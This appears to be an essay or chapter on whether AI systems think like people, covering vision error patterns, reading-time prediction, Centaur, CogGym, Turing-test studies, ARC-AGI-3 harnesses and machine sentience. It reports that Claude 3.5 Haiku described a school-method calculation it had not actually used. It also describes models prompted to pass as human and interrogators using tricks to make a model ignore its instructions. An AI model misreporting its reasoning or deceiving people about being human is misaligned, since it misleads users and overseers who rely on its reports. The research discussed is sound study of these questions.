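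Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of quite different designs made similar mistakes to one another, and so did different people, but the agreement between networks and people was only a little above chance. One of the networks, CORnet-S, was then among the best at predicting neural activity in monkeys, yet its mistakes were much like those of an ordinary network. A network can therefore predict neural activity well without making mistakes like people's. Some later networks did better on both measures, and Linsley and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that networks' patterns of error had grown more like people's as their accuracy improved.

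Error consistency becomes less useful when a network is much better than people. If the person still gets 80 pictures right and the network gets 99, chance agreement is 0.794. Even if the network's only mistake is on a picture that the person also got wrong, they agree on just 81 pictures, and κ is about 0.08. A low score therefore can't show whether the network used a different method or the same method with fewer mistakes. To tell these apart, a researcher has to make the pictures harder, for example by blurring them, until the network makes enough mistakes to study.

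### Models that read too well

Readers slow down at words they do not expect. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so researchers can use it to estimate how unexpected a word is. The usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Earlier studies had generally found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisals fitted people's reading times.

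In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that, in three families of models, the larger ones predicted text better but human reading times worse. This was true both when people pressed a key to reveal each word and when equipment tracked their eyes.

Memorisation may explain this, because larger models greatly underestimated the time that people spend on names. A model that has effectively memorised long stretches of text may predict the surname of an obscure politician, whereas a reader who has never heard of him needs time to take it in. In a second paper that year, Oh and Schuler found that models fitted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that further training usually made the fit worse.

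This is a clear case of greater skill with less resemblance to people, but the difference may come from what the networks know rather than how they predict words. Two people who predicted words in the same way would still find different words surprising if one had read a thousand times as much as the other.

### Centaur and the rockets

Another approach is to train a model to match people rather than to do well. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million human choices. The resulting model, Centaur, usually predicted the choices of people not in its training data better than the models psychologists had designed for each task. Binz and colleagues saw it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

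Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that this conclusion commits an "ascription fallacy" by explaining a machine's output by the process that produces similar output in people. They examined one of Centaur's tasks in detail, a game in which the player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent. On arrival the player chooses one of two aliens, who may have treasure.

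Suppose the first rocket goes to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the first rocket again, while one who thinks about where the rockets usually go will take the second, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Some people mostly use one strategy, some mostly use the other, and some mix them. Centaur produced a similar range of behaviour when it played the game by itself.

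The test scores each model on the probability, P, that it gives to the choices people actually made. The score is the average of −ln P, so lower is better. The scores for Centaur and the two models it was originally compared with come from a version of the game about magic carpets, which was not in Centaur's training.

| System | Average penalty | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
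| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with a file about the task | 0.54 | 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues supplied the second row. They argue that if an ordinary language model with a file about the game's rewards can nearly match Centaur, then Centaur's success is no sign of a humanlike process. But their control experiment weakens this comparison. When they removed the current round's reward from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's penalty rose to 0.669, close to the penalty for guessing. A player does not learn the reward until after choosing, so the model may have done well by using information that neither people nor Centaur had. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by a different method from the one used for Centaur, and they warn that the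 two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

They also scored Centaur's internal workings and decided that it met only one of four requirements taken from theories of human learning. It can retain what happened earlier in the game, but its memory has nothing like the human limit of three or four items, it has no explicit record of how often each rocket goes to each planet, and its connections do not change while it plays. The last objection is doubtful, because Centaur might keep a running estimate of each rocket's value in its temporary activity without changing its connections, and nobody could tell from its general design whether it does.

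Their main criticism does not depend on these details. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people's choices, so we should expect it to predict them well whether or not it makes choices the way people do. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore close to 1. The same would be true of Turing's machine, which makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

### CogGym's eleven experiments

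General-purpose language models still resemble people more as they get larger, even though nobody trained them specifically to match participants in experiments. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or where a moving object will end up. They measured fit by R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. For comparison, they also measured how well one half of the human participants matched the other half, adjusting for the smaller groups.

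| Type of experiment | Best model's fit to people | People's fit to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among models whose size is public, larger ones fitted the human data better in all three types of experiment. But over the same period, models improved much faster on tests of mathematics and programming. Poor data probably does not explain the gap between models and people. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

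Wu and colleagues also considered whether the models differ from people because the models are better. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73 and people averaged 0.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's answers were more humanlike in the experiments where it did better relative to people (correlation 0.72). The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that superhuman models are less humanlike.

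That is a fair description of their data, but they could hardly have found anything else. With only 11 experiments, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.93. More importantly, Gemini did not outperform people on average. Where people are mostly right, a model that makes many mistakes will become more like them just by correcting its mistakes. The interesting question is whether it stays like them once it outperforms them. If Linsley and colleagues had tested only networks that scored below 70 per cent on ImageNet, they too would have found that better networks were more like brains.

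Most of CogGym's other experiments involve judgements that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. A model can answer differently from most people, but it is hard to say what a superhuman answer would be.

### Fair comparisons

Models matched people least closely on video. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the models process images poorly or struggle with long inputs. If so, a model might reason about moving objects much as people do but give different answers because it has misjudged where the objects are, so giving both the same test is not always enough to compare them fairly.

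Two of the three precautions Firestone recommends in his paper on performance and competence concern the limits on people and machines. The first is to limit the machine as people are limited. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a researcher might blur the outer part of each picture given to a network. The second is to limit people as the machine is limited. A network that labels pictures usually has to choose from a fixed list, while people can describe what they see in their own words, so a researcher might ask people to choose from the same list.

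Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone tested this second precaution with patterns that look like meaningless noise or texture to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose among labels that a network might give, they picked the network's own label more often than chance. The patterns had seemed to show that networks process images nothing like people do, but some of that apparent difference came from letting people answer "that's just static".

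Firestone's third precaution is to give each system a version of the task that suits it, as psychologists do when they compare species. This takes some judgement, because changing the task too much means testing a different ability. Overlooking even one difference, such as the amount of practice, can change the result. Students caught up with the chimpanzee Ayumu after they had practised for a long time.

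Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, argue that a network can outperform people and still be relevant to human psychology. Psychologists have long used models of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information it has. These models usually do better than people, but they can describe people well once psychologists add random noise, limited memory or rough approximations. A researcher could add noise to an accurate vision network until it recognised only as many pictures as people do. If it then made mistakes on the same pictures as people, the original network might use the same procedure as they do, without their slips.

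Ma and Peters also warn that "superhuman" often describes success on a narrow range of tests. Some networks that played Atari games at or above a human level did very badly when researchers moved objects on the screen by a few pixels. Ma and Peters recommend comparing people and networks on how long they spend on different problems and how they improve with practice, as well as how often they are right.

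### How a language model added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked inside one of them while it did a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=". The model did not work from right to left and carry. It followed two routes at the same time:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum somewhere around 92.
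- The other route dealt with the last digits. It recognised a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, whose sum must end in 5.

The model then combined the two results. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95. This method works without carrying the 1 from 6 + 9.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. People usually explain such sums this way in the text that the model learned from. Someone who judged only by the correct answer and the explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model added as schoolchildren do.

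The model doesn't just look up memorised sums either. The part that recognised a 6 and a 9 was also active in other contexts, including references to a scientific journal, where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. A person in a hurry might use a similar method, noticing that 36 and 59 come to a bit over 90 and that the answer ends in 5. If so, the model would share a procedure with that person but not with a child doing sums on paper.

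Lindsey and colleagues traced the procedure in a second, more interpretable network, which they had trained to imitate the original model's internal steps. The imitation leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and it could reach the same intermediate results in a different way. It also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. To check their account, the researchers suppressed particular features in the original model and looked at how its behaviour changed, which is another use of Mill's Method of Difference. They wrote that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

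A diagram for one sum also does not show how the model does other sums, or how it adds when it can write out its steps before answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and later models may add differently.

The model's errors on sums with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 46, could provide a separate check. A model that found the last digit correctly but misjudged the size of the answer might easily give 68 or 88, and a child using the school method could not get either by forgetting a carry. An answer of 85 to the earlier sum would not help, because a child who forgot to carry would make the same mistake as a model whose estimate was too low.

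## What passing the Turing test shows about minds, 2024–2026

Lindsey and colleagues could suppress parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku to check how it added two numbers. Most people who talk to a language model see only its replies, like the interrogator in Turing's imitation game. Several research groups have tested language models with versions of that game. In the best-known experiment, interrogators picked one model as the human more often than they picked the actual person.

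### Five minutes with a person and a machine

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four games as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

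The experiment mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In some games, they received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus facts about the game and recent news. In others, they also received a persona, with instructions to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without the persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the person.

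| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Interrogators guessing at random would have picked the machine as the human half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73 per cent of its games overall. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not simply guessing.

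Llama's result with the students is less clear. It won 49 of 108 games, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it is not significantly below half. But this result is compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the students may have been somewhat better than chance at spotting it.

A machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare both witnesses with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Nobody had told the human witnesses to use slang, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have done equally well if they had played the same part as the machine.

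A machine that wins 73 per cent of its games is not strictly indistinguishable from a person, because an interrogator who knew about this result could pick whichever witness seemed *less* human and be right about 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also seem more human than others if two of them competed. This is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it also means that winning shows how well a witness meets interrogators' expectations, which may differ from how people actually write.

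### What the interrogators looked for

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions did, in only 12 per cent. They most often cited a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation as the reason for their verdict. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something they thought any AI would know. Turing had expected such suspicion when he suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

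The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used well-known tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions. Few people tried these methods, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. But their success suggests that most games did not test the models very hard. Descartes had asked for a sensible answer to whatever anyone said, and small talk is only a small part of that.

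Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports Bergen's view that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. Part of the skill therefore came from the people who wrote the persona. But they did not know what interrogators would ask, so the model had to produce the replies itself.

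### Turing's conditions

Jones and Bergen kept Turing's three players, his typed messages and his preference for interrogators who were not experts on machines. They took the five-minute limit from his prediction about the year 2000. That prediction was not part of his criterion, as *Who are you?* (2026) also points out. They also compared the machine's success with chance, whereas Turing had proposed comparing it with a man's success at imitating a woman.

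In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran both of Turing's imitation games without a time limit. Interrogators identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, but identified a man imitating a woman in only 16 of 37. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's criterion, which compares how often interrogators are wrong in the two games.

Games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that a five-minute limit stops interrogators from examining the players as closely as they otherwise would. The limit probably does not explain why their result differs from Jones and Bergen's, even if that conclusion is true. Game length had no significant effect on whether their interrogators were right, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed in 15-minute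 games.

The model and its instructions are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences at a time. Giving the same model both sets of instructions could separate these causes. The missing comparison with a man and a woman may matter less. Interrogators' success in that game did not differ significantly from chance, so Temtsin and colleagues accept 50 per cent as a simpler benchmark, although 37 games are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

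Other tests keep fewer of Turing's conditions. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a machine, players identified it correctly in 60 per cent of games. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants judged whole group discussions and mistook those written by language models for human ones in 39 per cent of cases. Someone who judges a finished discussion cannot follow up a suspicious answer, so success in this test is weaker evidence of what a model can do in conversation.

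### How uneven are current systems?

Descartes expected any machine that surpassed people at some tasks to fail at others. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to fit this description. It had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves.

The failure depended partly on how the model was connected to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed long sessions so that the model could continue them. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

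ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two such set-ups for a later model. Each uses a different harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The standard harness of ARC Prize, which designed the games, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

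Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, so the harness made more difference than the effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including an earlier one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

*Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent of this kind as a model together with its harness, so a score on ARC-AGI-3 measures the two together. The second harness is closer to the human conditions in one way, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and because it thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes.

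With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It thus outperformed people at learning unfamiliar games, where ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage. In its notes, Astra kept track of objects, rules and plans, as a person might, but it wrote in a dense algebraic shorthand of its own. The notes are not enough to establish whether the reasoning behind them resembled a person's.

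The results also do not rule out important gaps in Astra's abilities. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the results do show that a test can easily exaggerate a gap. A low score on the standard harness is weak evidence that the model cannot learn the games, because a model that can learn them might also score badly if it loses its earlier reasoning.

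### When a failure is not a lack of ability

Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, a researcher asks a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Models often do worse on this question than when the researcher compares the probabilities they assign to the two sentences. To answer the question, a model must both be sensitive to grammar and be able to report a judgement about it.

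In another example, people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples first, they matched or outperformed people, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

It can be hard to tell whether a test puts an unfair obstacle in a model's way. Models that solve letter-sequence puzzles do worse when researchers reorder the alphabet. One group took this as evidence that the models cannot reason by analogy. Another blamed the counting that the new puzzles require. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people have to count too, but can look back at the alphabet while counting.

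A model's defender could blame any failure on an obstacle of this kind. The explanation becomes convincing if removing the obstacle improves performance without giving away the answer. OpenAI's change to ARC-AGI-3 seems to meet this condition, because the new settings gave the model back its own reasoning but did not tell it the rules of the games.

### The argument from breadth

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. Their article, *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence?*, cites the 73 per cent result from the Turing test along with models' achievements in mathematics, science and programming. The argument runs roughly as follows:

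1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of the breadth and depth of what they can do, without examining their brains.
2. Current language models show enough breadth and depth by the same standard.
3. General intelligence is the best explanation of such performance.
4. Therefore the models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues hold that a system can be intelligent without being perfect, doing everything, or working as people do. No one person can do everything people can do, so they think it unfair to demand this of a machine. By this standard, a few gaps in ability don't count against intelligence, which answers the argument from unevenness better than a list of successes would.

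Breadth is good evidence that a system is not a narrow device such as a chess program, but weaker evidence that it is not a very large collection of special abilities. Descartes thought nobody could fit enough separate arrangements into one machine to handle every situation, but Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable connections and was trained on far more text than anyone could read. Success on tasks unlike anything in the training text is better evidence of a general ability, and Astra's performance on unfamiliar games provides some evidence of this kind.

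The dispute is partly about what "general intelligence" means. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A model already good at a thousand subjects could meet Chen and colleagues' standard but fail this one if it needed far more practice than a person to learn another one. Jones and Bergen also interpret the Turing test more cautiously. They suggest that it now measures how humanlike a witness seems, because machines have become so good at intellectual tasks that intelligence alone no longer makes them convincing.

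If general intelligence is an ability, a machine can have it without using the method people use. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that any difference in method shows that a machine's solution is not general. A critic might answer that human thought is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from people's writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a condition that every thinker must meet.

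A high test score doesn't show that a machine is similar to people, and can even be evidence that it isn't. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests of common sense and social understanding. On average, people agreed with the official answers only about 70 per cent of the time. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than if they had guessed. For example, most of them found "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" fairly supportive, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

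A model with a perfect score on that test would outperform people but be unlike them. Its score might show only that it had learned the test-writers' opinions. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level performance from humanlike performance, which includes errors, uncertainty and disagreement similar to people's. They see little reason for a machine to make human mistakes in mathematics, where a proof can settle who is right.

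### Signs of feeling that a machine could learn from us

A machine can multiply without using the human method, but it is less clear that it could feel pain without sharing some of the causes of pain in us. Behavioural evidence is also harder to interpret for pain than for multiplication.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs given small electric shocks were more likely to leave their shells if they were in a kind they liked less. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which a simple reflex would not explain. Many researchers count such trade-offs as some evidence that an animal feels pain.

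In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked language models to score as many points as possible in a game, but told them that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain became intense enough.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who co-wrote the study, has explained why this result is much weaker evidence of feeling than the crabs' behaviour. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he describes what he calls the gaming problem. Language models, unlike crabs, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of people avoiding pain, complaining about it and putting up with it for a reward. They can therefore reproduce the signs by which we recognise feeling, whether or not they feel anything.

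Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed in 2017 to test a machine that had no access to what people say about consciousness. If it still began to wonder about an inner life, it could not be copying us. This would be a better test, but it would be hard to carry out with a language model because people mention their feelings in nearly every kind of writing. A model trained without that writing might not learn enough language to take the test.

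### The butterfly and the chatbot

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that we should treat aliens and robots differently even if they behave alike. If we met aliens who had built a civilisation, we could assume they were conscious. Otherwise we would have to suppose that we were extraordinarily lucky to be conscious when equally sophisticated creatures were not.

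They argue that this assumption does not extend to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. They compare such machines to mimics in nature. Monarch butterflies taste bad to birds, and their orange and black wings are a reliable sign of this. The viceroy butterfly has similar wings because birds tend to avoid insects that look like monarchs. A naturalist who knows this cannot infer the viceroy's taste from its wings, because the advantage of looking like a monarch explains them whatever the viceroy tastes like. Similarly, a chatbot produces humanlike sentences because its makers trained it on human sentences, and this explains its talk of feelings whether or not it has any.

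The argument removes a reason for believing that the chatbot is conscious but does not show that it isn't. The viceroy butterfly illustrates this too. Biologists long supposed that it was a harmless mimic of the monarch. In 1991, David Ritland and Lincoln Brower fed both butterflies to birds, with the wings removed so that the birds could not judge by appearance, and found that viceroys taste about as bad as monarchs.

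The same conversation can support some conclusions more strongly than others. Suppose a woman describes a throbbing toothache to a chatbot, which tells her that the nerve is probably inflamed and that she should see a dentist soon. The dentist confirms the inflammation. If the chatbot is right about many unfamiliar cases, this is strong evidence that it can solve such problems.

If a chatbot usually gives the same advice as a dentist, that is only weak evidence that it reasons as she does. She may work from her knowledge of what happens inside a tooth, and the chatbot from patterns in thousands of written cases. To distinguish these two ways of reasoning, a researcher could invent a patient whose symptoms usually indicate one problem but whose anatomy makes that problem impossible.

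Suppose the chatbot also says that it knows how miserable toothache is. A chatbot that had only read other people's complaints would be about as likely to say this as one that felt pain, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The woman's complaint is much better evidence that she is in pain, partly because she shares our ancestry, which matters in Sober's argument. The chatbot's accurate diagnosis does not make its remark more credible.

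### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept all this and still think that the chatbot might feel pain, because functionalism holds that the right organisation is enough for pain, however a system came to have it. Someone who starts by copying a brave friend may eventually become brave. Similarly, training a network to predict what people in pain write might give it states that work as pain does in people, if having such states was the best way to make the predictions.

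David Chalmers argued for the importance of organisation in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that her toothache is terrible. If chips could not support feeling, her pain would have to fade or stop suddenly while she continued to believe and report that it was as bad as ever. Chalmers thought it more plausible that the pain would stay the same.

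Someone who thinks that feeling requires living cells can accept that the person in Chalmers's thought experiment would be mistaken about her own pain. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument concerns a system that copies the brain's organisation neuron by neuron. A chatbot resembles a person in what it writes, but so would Block's table of stored replies. The functionalist reply therefore shows how a chatbot could feel pain, but an investigator would have to examine its internal states to find out whether it has the right ones. Functionalists would also have to agree on how closely those states must match ours.

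Asking a model about something it could not have learned from human writing can reduce the gaming problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added a pattern associated with a particular concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. It could not have learned from any text which concept he had chosen, so some of its reports must have depended on its internal state. But reporting an internal state is not enough to show that a system feels anything, since a car's low-oil warning light also does this.
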